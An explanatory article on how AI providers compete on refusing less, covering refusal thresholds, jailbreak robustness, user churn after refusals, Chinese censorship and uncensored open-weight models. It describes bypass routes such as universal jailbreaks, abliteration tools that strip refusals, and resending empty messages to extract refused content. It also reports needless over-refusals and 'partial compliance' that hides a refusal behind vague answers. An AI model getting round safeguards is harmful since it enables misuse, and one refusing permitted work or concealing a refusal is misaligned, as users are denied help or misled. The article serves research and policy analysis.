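# Permissiveness as a Selling Point among AI Model Providers

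## What permissiveness and robustness mean for a model provider

Every firm that offers an AI model decides what the model will decline to do. *Permissiveness* is how much a provider lets its users do, through its written rules, its models' trained behaviour, its filters or its contracts. A model or filter makes a *refusal* when it declines all or part of a request. Providers differ widely in permissiveness. In 2025 and 2026, some providers and many makers of altered "uncensored" models have competed for users partly by refusing less than their rivals.

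After the social network X announced new curbs on the public output of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualized images of people, sometimes warning explicitly that the person did not consent. Grok still produced such images, including in response to 29 of the 43 prompts in the second batch, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Reuters also ran identical or near-identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any image. The sample is small and the reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test does not establish how often Grok produces such images in general, but it does show that competing firms' chatbots refused requests that Grok fulfilled.

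### Where a provider sets its limits

A provider can set limits on the use of its model in four places: a usage policy, the model's training, separate filters, and contracts with particular customers. Different people can change the limits in each.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the service. Only the provider can change it, and can do so quickly. The policy doesn't block anything by itself, so a provider with a strict policy can still be permissive in practice. Grok's written policy forbids sexualizing children, yet around the start of January 2026 the chatbot posted pictures of scantily dressed minors on X, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported.

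Trained refusals are those a provider builds into the model itself through training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, aims both to maximize users' freedom and to minimize harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on the model) can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. Roasting a user is restricted only by a default against abuse, so the model should generally do it if the user asks. The provider alone decides the training, and customers can change the defaults only within limits the provider sets.

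That division does not hold for an *open-weight model*, a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can retrain it or edit out its refusals. An *uncensored model* is one that someone has altered or trained to refuse little or nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply.

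A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges dangerous. Rerouting often means a *fallback*, in which the provider passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, customers using the programming interface for its Gemini models cannot disable built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. App developers, though not necessarily their end users, can loosen or tighten additional filters in four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video-game dialogue writer, who might allow more material that the filter rates as dangerous. Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default and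 relies on the model's trained behaviour for most uses.

Most refusals of plainly worded harmful requests come from the model's training rather than the provider's filter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models through a commercial gateway and counted the models' own refusals separately from filter blocks. The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases and declined in their own words in 77%. In the other 2%, an error message showed that a filter had intervened before any answer appeared. These blocks were concentrated at a few firms, reaching 9.5% of prompts for both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, while the open-weight models had none. The study did not test disguised requests, where a separate filter has more to add.

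Contract terms are the only layer a customer can negotiate. A large buyer may negotiate an exception to the usage policy or the removal of a filter that interferes with its work, and military customers have pressed hardest for such changes. A milder arrangement is *verified access*, in which the provider loosens safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### Threshold and robustness

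The *refusal threshold* is the level of suspected harm above which a provider's system declines a request. A high threshold makes a system permissive and a low one makes it strict. *Robustness* is how well a safeguard keeps working when someone deliberately tries to get past it, usually with a *jailbreak*, an input crafted to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A tester can find the threshold by making plain requests and recording which ones the system declines, then measure robustness by rewording those requests and recording how much effort it takes to get an answer.

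AISI's work shows that robustness can change a lot while permissiveness stays roughly the same. Its testers attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, that were both trained to refuse requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the earlier system, but breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI reports finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests, in every system it has tested. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI attributes the differences mostly to the effort and resources that firms put into their defences.

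A model can also be permissive yet moderately robust, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was on biology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models in the comparison. Yet public jailbreaks helped attackers little and often made the answers less detailed. CAISI cautions that it tested only prompt-based attacks, and that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

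| | Easily bypassed | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissive** (high threshold) | An uncensored open-weight model, which refuses little and whose remaining refusals anyone can remove | GLM-5.2 on biology in CAISI's tests, against prompts only |
| **Strict** (low threshold) | The earlier system in AISI's pair, which gave way to a known jailbreak in 10 minutes | The later system in AISI's pair, which took an expert more than seven hours |

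Ordinary customers experience the threshold directly because it determines what happens to their requests. Few try jailbreaks, so most have no reason to notice robustness until it interferes with their use of the model.

### Why one filter ties the two together

Robustness gets in customers' way because of how a filter works. Suppose a classifier gives every request a score *s* between 0 and 1, higher for more suspect, and the provider blocks every request that scores at or above a cutoff *t*. Two quantities then matter:

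- the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmful);
- the share of harmless requests that it blocks, P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmless).

Lowering *t* can only raise both. Suppose an attacker disguises a request by wrapping it in a story or using laboratory vocabulary, which lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6, while a vaccine researcher's honest question scores 0.65. Any cutoff low enough to catch the attacker also blocks the researcher. The researcher's question is then a *false positive*, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and many false positives together amount to *over-refusal*. With this one filter, the provider can gain robustness only by becoming stricter with everyone.

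The dilemma is hardest for *dual-use requests*, whose answers serve both legitimate work and harm, as in virology or the analysis of software exploits. AISI observes that categories of misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against without compromising good uses. Cybersecurity has many benign applications, and in CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI had written with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even under a jailbreak. But CAISI recorded no refusals on ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step with no such purpose stated. The model apparently refused based on the stated purpose, which an attacker can simply leave out.

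Providers can reduce the tradeoff between permissiveness and robustness, though doing so has drawbacks. A better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly, so the same cutoff blocks fewer harmless requests and allows fewer harmful ones. A fallback gives wrongly flagged customers a weaker answer instead of none. Verified access gives the provider information that the text of a request lacks. None of these removes the problem, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate affects many paying customers, and some of them will try a rival.

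### Loose on one subject, strict on another

A single ranking of firms from strict to loose would hide most of the important differences, because thresholds vary by subject. In the test by Li and colleagues, the compliance rate ran from 8% for a small Llama model to 38% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The spread between subjects was wider. Across all the models, refusals reached 95% for violent crimes but only 47% for specialized advice, which covers matters such as medicine and law. The four subjects that matter most commercially are political speech, sexual content, dual-use science and cyber work, and military use. A single provider's treatment can also differ between products and subjects. xAI's filter on text requests intervened as often as Google's in the test by Li and colleagues, but its Grok image generator was the outlier in the Reuters comparison.

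Many Chinese models are open-weight, and their makers promote them as open, yet they refuse political questions that Western models answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from elsewhere. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). With Chinese-language prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time.

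Counting only refusals understates the gap, because DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu weigh two rival explanations for these gaps. Chinese training data is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the difference between answers in Chinese and English was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Weaker technology and different customer tastes also seem unlikely to explain the gap, because it shrank markedly on 30 less sensitive questions, where they should still have had an effect. Regulation is therefore a likely factor. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and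 services able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM refused least of the four, perhaps because the version tested predates the rules, or because of its academic origins. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and cannot prove the cause. If regulation is the cause, the political threshold of these models is a condition of doing business in China, and competition for users can do little to change it.

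Political strictness did not carry over to other subjects. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US reference models did. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. Language also affects censorship, in some models more than Pan and Xu's averages suggest. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Once a model's weights are public, other developers can also change its political answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an open DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps,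 while a model other developers derived from it answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

### Two questions and three candidate answers

Competition over permissiveness raises two questions. One is whether it has led mainstream firms, those that sell to ordinary consumers and large businesses, to refuse fewer requests. The other is whether it limits how much money any one firm can spend on safeguards that hold up against determined misuse, and how many customers it can lose because of them.

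The most worrying possibility is a race to the bottom, in which one firm loosens its restrictions, its rivals lose users and loosen theirs in response, and firms eventually allow requests that could cause serious harm. Evidence of such a race would be firms loosening their restrictions after a competitor does, especially if they cite the competitor as the reason.

The market might instead split, with permissive products serving the people who want them and mainstream firms keeping their thresholds or relaxing them only for verified adults and vetted professionals. Growth in uncensored models would then be weak evidence about the largest providers' policies.

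It is also possible that firms are correcting needless refusals. Early filters and cautious training blocked many harmless requests, and a firm that stops blocking them becomes more permissive without becoming more dangerous. In that case, refusals of harmless requests would fall while refusals of harmful ones held steady or rose. The overall refusal rate could fall either from this correction or from a race to be more permissive, so it is more useful to measure the two kinds of request separately.

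How robust a single firm can be depends on which of these possibilities holds. In a race, every false positive sends customers to a more permissive rival, which limits how careful a firm can be. In a split market, a strict firm can keep the customers who prefer strictness or don't mind it. If firms are mainly correcting mistakes, better classifiers that spare harmless users can also catch more attackers, and a single firm can be much more robust than it could in a race.

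## What a refusal costs a provider in users

A race toward permissiveness can only happen if users leave firms whose models refuse them. If most users rephrase and carry on, a strict firm loses few users and its rivals gain few by refusing less. A provider could measure the loss by answering some users and refusing others at random, but it would have to answer risky requests that its own policy forbids. Outside researchers cannot run that test, so they have relied on votes between rival answers, public conversation logs, and surveys.

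### Votes between two answers

On Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these match-ups in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He kept only those with a single request and two answers, so that nothing later in a conversation could affect the vote.

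Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing. An *ethical refusal* is made on grounds of safety, law or propriety. A *technical refusal* is made on grounds of missing ability or information, as when someone asks for today's gold price and the model has no live data. Pasch separately counted *disclaimers*, which are answers that attempt the task but include a warning.

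| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |

Refusals tend to be short, and voters like long answers, so some of this gap could come from length alone. Pasch ran a regression that controlled for the two models, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the wording of the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. An ethical disclaimer, where the model warns the user and then answers, lowered it by only 7.

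Many of the refusals look needless. Pasch ran the requests behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and the tool did not flag 70% of them. The unflagged requests included light jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Firms that loosen their restrictions may mostly be correcting mistakes, though Pasch warns that the tool can miss subtler harmful requests.

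Refusals of flagged requests were also unpopular, winning 11% of their match-ups compared with 7% for refusals of unflagged requests. This isn't surprising, because the voter made the request. Among flagged requests, Pasch reports that refusals won 15% of the time on illicit activity and 5% on sexual or violent content. These figures are less reliable, because the win, loss and tie rates are identical for 42 sexual requests and 234 violent ones, which may be an error.

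Votes are also a poor measure of what people will pay for. Voting is free, and the voter sees a rival's answer on the same screen. A subscriber whose chatbot refuses has to open another service, and perhaps pay for it, to find out whether a competitor would have answered. Arena users choose to spend time comparing models, so they may be quicker than most people to notice a better answer elsewhere. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of all answers in the data, so even a heavy penalty on each one might have little effect on a user's overall opinion of a model.

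### From votes to market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to estimate how refusals affect the market shares of competing models. Their tool is a *discrete choice model*, which economists use to describe how people pick one option from a list. The model gives each option a score, called its utility. The score adds up the features that people like or dislike, each with its own weight, plus a random part for tastes that nobody recorded. Each person picks the option with the highest score. The researcher sees only the choices and works backwards to the weights that make those choices most likely. In the simplest version, a user who compares options A and B picks A with probability

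P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)),

where U(A) and U(B) are the two scores without their random parts.

Once the weights are known, the researcher can change a feature and recalculate everyone's choices. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, builds a related model from LMArena votes. Caoui averages an LLM's scores on single answers over the mix of requests that people typically make to get a score for the whole product, then simulates users choosing among products. Kireyev and Vitorino include refusals and also model whether users make a risky request in the first place.

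One study found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but also refused more often than open-source models. Weaker open-source models could therefore compete for users with risky requests. If a regulator imposed the same moderation policy on every model, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary firms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong proprietary model scores 2 when it answers, a weaker open model scores 1, and a refusal by either scores −1. When both answer, the formula gives the strong model 73% of choices. When the strong model refuses and the weaker one answers, the strong model gets 12%. If a fifth of all requests are risky and the strong model refuses them all, its overall share is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 61%. The weaker model gains only because its rival is stricter, so a uniform rule that made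 both treat risky requests alike would remove the gain. If both answered them, the strong model's share would return to 73%. If both refused and users stopped making such requests, it would get 73% of the requests that remained.

The London School of Economics issued the study, but its online repository has only an abstract without figures, so the size of the risky segment is unclear. A large firm would have little reason to change its policy if the segment were 2% of requests, but might if it were 20%.

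The result fits a split market, but it also shows why the split might not last. The firms now serving the risky segment have weaker models, so a proprietary firm that loosened its rules could probably take much of that segment from them. A uniform rule would remove that incentive for firms that obeyed it, but would do little about open-weight models that users run and modify themselves.

How much a strict firm loses also depends on whether people use one chatbot or several. Caoui calculates the loss in both extremes. In one, a user picks the best model for each request, so a strict firm loses only the risky requests. In the other, a user chooses a single firm for everything, so the strict firm loses or keeps all of that user's requests, depending on how good it is at the user's other tasks. Capability seems to matter a lot. Caoui estimates that better model intelligence produced 61% of the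 average user's gain from new models between July 2024 and July 2025, and 71% of the gain in coding. A firm with the most capable model would therefore probably lose fewer users by refusing requests than one whose model is only as good as its rivals'.

### The same request, refused and answered

Votes show which answer people preferred, but not whether they stopped using a model that refused them. In *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"), Kireyev (2026) studied what users did after a refusal. Simply comparing users who met a refusal with users who did not would be misleading, because the two groups asked for different things, and people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. For one open model, Koala-13b, the simple comparison suggested that refusals lowered the rate of continued conversation by 21 percentage points. After Kireyev adjusted for what users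 had asked, the estimate fell to 3 points.

The adjustment relies on the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in the next. Kireyev proceeded as follows:

1. He collected 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a research demonstration site in 2023, and WildChat came from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025.
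2. A language model labelled the first answer in each conversation as a refusal or not.
3. A moderation tool scored how risky each opening request was, and Kireyev kept only those above a low cutoff, where most refusals occur.
4. Software converted each request into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Kireyev could then compare refused requests with near-identical ones that the same model had answered.
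5. He recorded whether the user sent another message after the first answer.

One user asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo for an episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. The same request appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Because the wording was identical, which user got the episode was largely a matter of chance.

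The quantity that Kireyev estimated is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if the user leaves, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. So τ is the average change in the chance of continuing, among conversations in which the model refused. Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done after an answer, so Kireyev predicted it from similar conversations in which the model had answered. For one refused *Encanto* request, the predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%. The user left, so that conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. Kireyev averaged these differences and corrected the result for errors in the predictions for users who had received answers.

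Some models appear in more than one conversation log, so there are 19 combinations of model and log. Thirteen of these, covering 11 models, had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table below, "general" means ordinary WildChat traffic, and "risky" means a larger sample drawn only from WildChat's riskier requests.

| Model | Log | Change in users continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
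| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
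| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven of the thirteen estimates show a clear loss of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who continued. These losses are large relative to the number of users who would have continued, because many stop after one answer anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that about 27% of the users refused by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo would have continued if it had answered, but only about 14% continued after the refusal. Across the seven cases, refusals cut the number of users who continued by roughly a quarter to a half.

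Among the six unclear results, the interval for GPT-4.1 mini is narrow and close to zero, so its refusals hardly changed whether people continued. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and for GPT-4o mini on risky requests, the intervals are so wide that a substantial loss remains possible. Llama-13b is a base model with no safety training.

Losses also depended on who was using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample, even though both samples came from the same website in the same months. A provider would therefore have to measure the loss among its own customers instead of taking it from a table of models.

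The loss shrank over successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, and was near zero for GPT-4.1 mini, whose conversations date from April to July 2025. Users may have become used to refusals, or the refusals may have improved. But the groups of users also changed, and the GPT-4.1 mini sample comes from only about 1,000 people, with repeat users accounting for 96% of its conversations. The trend is too weak to predict how users of 2026 models react.

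### What users do when they stay

A user who continues after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Kireyev had a language model classify the user's next message in 3,046 conversations that continued after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak or escalated in some other way, compared with 6.5% after an ordinary answer. Complaints made up 8%, compared with 1% after an ordinary answer. Kireyev therefore treats his estimates as a lower bound on the loss of satisfied users.

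GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model with a sizeable positive estimate, is an extreme case. In 41% of the conversations that continued after it refused, the user sent an empty message, which made the model generate a new reply. In a spot check, that reply often contained the material the model had just refused to give. The extra messages came from persistent users who had found an easy way around the refusal. A refusal that depends on chance gives little protection against users who can ask again, and it still drives away some who ask only once.

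### How far the log evidence reaches

Kireyev assumes that only the request's content and risk score influenced both the refusal and the user's next step. He tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. For six of the thirteen estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. He also repeated the analysis with a different model labelling the refusals. Six of the seven clear losses held up, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

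The method works poorly for the strictest models, whose providers might lose the most users by refusing. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones for comparison. The two early models from the US company Anthropic had too few refusals in the logs for a precise estimate.

The more serious limitation is that users who leave a conversation may not leave the provider. Someone who closes a chat after a refusal might return an hour later with a different question, try a rival once, or cancel a subscription, and the logs don't show which. Both websites were free, so their users had no subscription to cancel, and many were enthusiasts or testers. Kireyev analyzed only conversations in English and warns against applying his figures to consumer products. He cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failed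 exchange, but that was a different kind of product, and failing to understand a banking question is not the same as refusing to answer.

Complaints can't show how many users a provider loses to refusals either. Customers complained about the strict filters on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, but people often complain without leaving or leave without complaining.

### Softer refusals

A provider may be able to reduce the cost of refusals without becoming more permissive by changing how its models decline. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each. The participants first read a neutral request together with a motive that they were to imagine having. For example, one request asked for classic jokes. The benign motive was to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to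 rework the jokes to offend particular groups. Participants then read a prewritten answer in one of five styles and rated it on scales such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. The styles were:

- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection, which declines but points to a safer related topic;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and without saying that it is declining;
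- full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best and flat refusals least, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. Partial compliance drew the mildest reaction of the four kinds of refusal, lowering every positive rating less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Redirections and refusals with reasons fell in between. The motive participants were asked to imagine made little overall difference to their ratings, which depended most on whether the answer matched what they expected the chatbot to do.

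Evidence from real conversations also supports this, though less clearly. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won more votes when they engaged with the wording of the request and when they were longer, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Kireyev split the refusals by GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 version at their median length. The shorter ones reduced continued conversation by 16.6 points and the longer ones by 9.6, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance.

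Chatbots rarely use partial compliance, the style of refusal that people mind least. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, it was the rarest way of declining a request with a malicious motive. They also tested six *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give higher-scoring ones. Partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked kind of refusal, so training with these reward models would push a chatbot away from it. In the 2026 test of 16 models on harmful requests, Li and colleagues found that refusals were mostly explicit and full of moral judgement, and that most models justified them by calling the request wrong rather than by citing a company rule. When the models softened a refusal, they usually did so by offering a safer alternative, and seldom through courtesy.

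Partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as an answer that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, has the drawback of hiding the refusal. A vaccine researcher who gets a flat refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a vague answer may think the model has no more information. The general information is also of little use to specialists, who usually know it already. Partial compliance therefore seems best suited to ordinary consumers with a passing interest in a sensitive topic. It does much less for the professional users who have the strongest commercial reasons to switch.

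Partial compliance makes permissiveness harder to measure. Li and colleagues count an answer as partial compliance if it delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for, while Zheng and colleagues treat a vaguer kind of partial answer as a form of refusal. A provider that replaced flat refusals with general answers could therefore seem to have loosened its rules even if it still withheld the same dangerous details.

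Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles, and each exchange ended after one answer. Participants said they would use the chatbot again, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

### Buyers who might prefer strictness

These measurements all concern the person who typed the request, but in much of the business market someone else pays for the chatbot. An employer that provides one to its staff, or a shop that puts one on its website, might value refusals that users find annoying, since a harmful or embarrassing answer would reflect badly on the company. Such buyers could make strictness profitable and so reduce the competitive pressure on providers to be permissive.

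The evidence that users stay with models that refuse more is indirect. According to Caoui, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms send the vast majority of their usage to a single model. Caoui also cites Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models dominated usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, even where open alternatives were cheaper and performed better. Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models refuse more than open ones, so many of these buyers are probably choosing the stricter product. They may be choosing it for reasons other than its strictness, such as reliability, technical support or the cost of rewriting software that already works with one model.

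A firm that relies on one model is less likely to switch over occasional refusals, because moving all its work is expensive. If it does switch, the provider loses the whole account. Refusals may therefore have little visible effect on business sales until they interfere with an important task, when the effect may be large.

Providers also don't have to offer every buyer the same strictness. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in content moderation between web chat and programming interfaces that ostensibly give access to the same model. A buyer that wants more refusals can add some itself, for example by turning on Google's adjustable filters, so its preference gives a provider little reason to make the underlying model stricter for everyone.

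Other business customers want fewer refusals. Kireyev points to companion apps, role-play platforms and customer-service bots, whose operators reach a model only through the provider's interface and cannot retrain it to refuse less. A refusal by the model can drive away their own customers. If the provider won't adjust its safeguards, their main alternative is to switch to another model, and all their users' requests go with them.

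## Uncensored open-weight models and the services sold on them

An app operator whose customers keep running into refusals can switch to a model that someone has already altered to refuse less. Many such models began as hobby projects. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, released versions of the open chatbots WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna after removing as many refusals as he could from their training examples. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, gives four reasons for making them:

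- No single set of values suits everyone. The open chatbots he altered had learned to refuse from answers that ChatGPT wrote, so they passed on the judgements of one American company. He wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group to have their own models.
- Refusals obstruct lawful uses, such as a novel with a murderous character, erotic role-play, or plain curiosity about how a bomb works.
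- A program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his car and toaster do.
- People who want to build their own rules into a model need one without OpenAI's rules to start from.

Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he notes that refusals protect the companies that run them from political and legal trouble. His reasons support uncensored models as a separate product for people who want one, which is closer to a split market than to a race toward permissiveness.

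The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford and other open-source developers grants instead of buying a stake in their work, so that they could continue "without the pressure to generate financial returns", according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Venice.ai, a paid chatbot service, later commissioned a model from Hartford, the creator of the Dolphin series of uncensored models.

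10a Labs, an AI security firm, also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. Dolphin models power 499 of them, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this share mainly to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's library includes Dolphin, so a developer can add it to an application with a single command.

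### What the alteration changes

Most makers of uncensored models use either retraining or *abliteration*. Retraining uses example conversations that contain no refusals, so the model learns to answer. Abliteration needs no new examples. Researchers have found that refusals depend largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity, and abliteration changes the parameters so that this pattern no longer forms, leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

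Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, said in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that abliteration exposes what a model could already do but doesn't make it more capable. The newly available answers may not have been tested for accuracy. Retraining can make a model more capable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes makers who train models on harmful material to make them better at producing it.

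Abliteration used to require specialist knowledge. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates it and can finish in a few minutes, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* on WXXI News. 10a Labs found that makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

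In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 models altered in this way and 5 unaltered ones on prompts covering election disinformation, criminal instructions, harassment and similar subjects. Another language model rated each answer, and he counted partial and full answers as compliance. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. For harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing script, compliance rose from near zero to over 75%. Compliance rose least on prompts that invited biased answers, partly because the unaltered models already answered many of them.

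The altered models still declined about a quarter of the requests, though Sokhansanj counted garbled and missing answers as refusals. Model size made little difference, and one model with about 14 billion parameters ranked fourth, ahead of several larger ones. The comparison between altered and unaltered models is rough because most of the altered models had no unaltered counterpart in the test. The ratings measured whether an answer was detailed and on topic, so a highly rated answer about making a dangerous substance could still be wrong.

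### Why the counts disagree

Most counts of uncensored models come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. They range from about 3,500 to 11,600.

| Source | Count | What it includes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608, to September 2025 | Altered text models and repackaged copies | Searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" |
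| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, including some that never had them | Inferred each model's status from its links to known uncensored models and datasets |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals, January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original alterations only, with 8,164 compressed copies counted separately | Searched by keyword and by prolific account, then had GPT-5 sort the results |
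| WXXI News | Over 6,000 in 2026, against about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models only | Took the number listed on Hugging Face |

Copies account for much of the disagreement between the counts. After someone publishes an altered model, others compress it to run on a home computer and upload the result as a new entry. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Its originals, copies and merged models total 12,182. This is the closest equivalent to Sokhansanj's 8,608, but it covers six more months.

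The definitions differ too. Sokhansanj's filters removed image and speech models but did not test whether text models with matching keywords had lost their refusals. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as false matches, which suggests that keyword searches alone overcount. It did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. Lin and colleagues included Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has more than 19 million downloads and was released without moderation. They tested 84 models chosen at random from their list, and all were uncensored by their definition.

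The count of over 6,000 abliterated models probably includes many copies, because it is larger than 10a Labs's count of originals made by every method. The tenfold rise since 2024 therefore overstates how many new models people altered. The number of originals published each month is a better measure, and it nearly quadrupled after Heretic was released.

### Selling the absence of refusals

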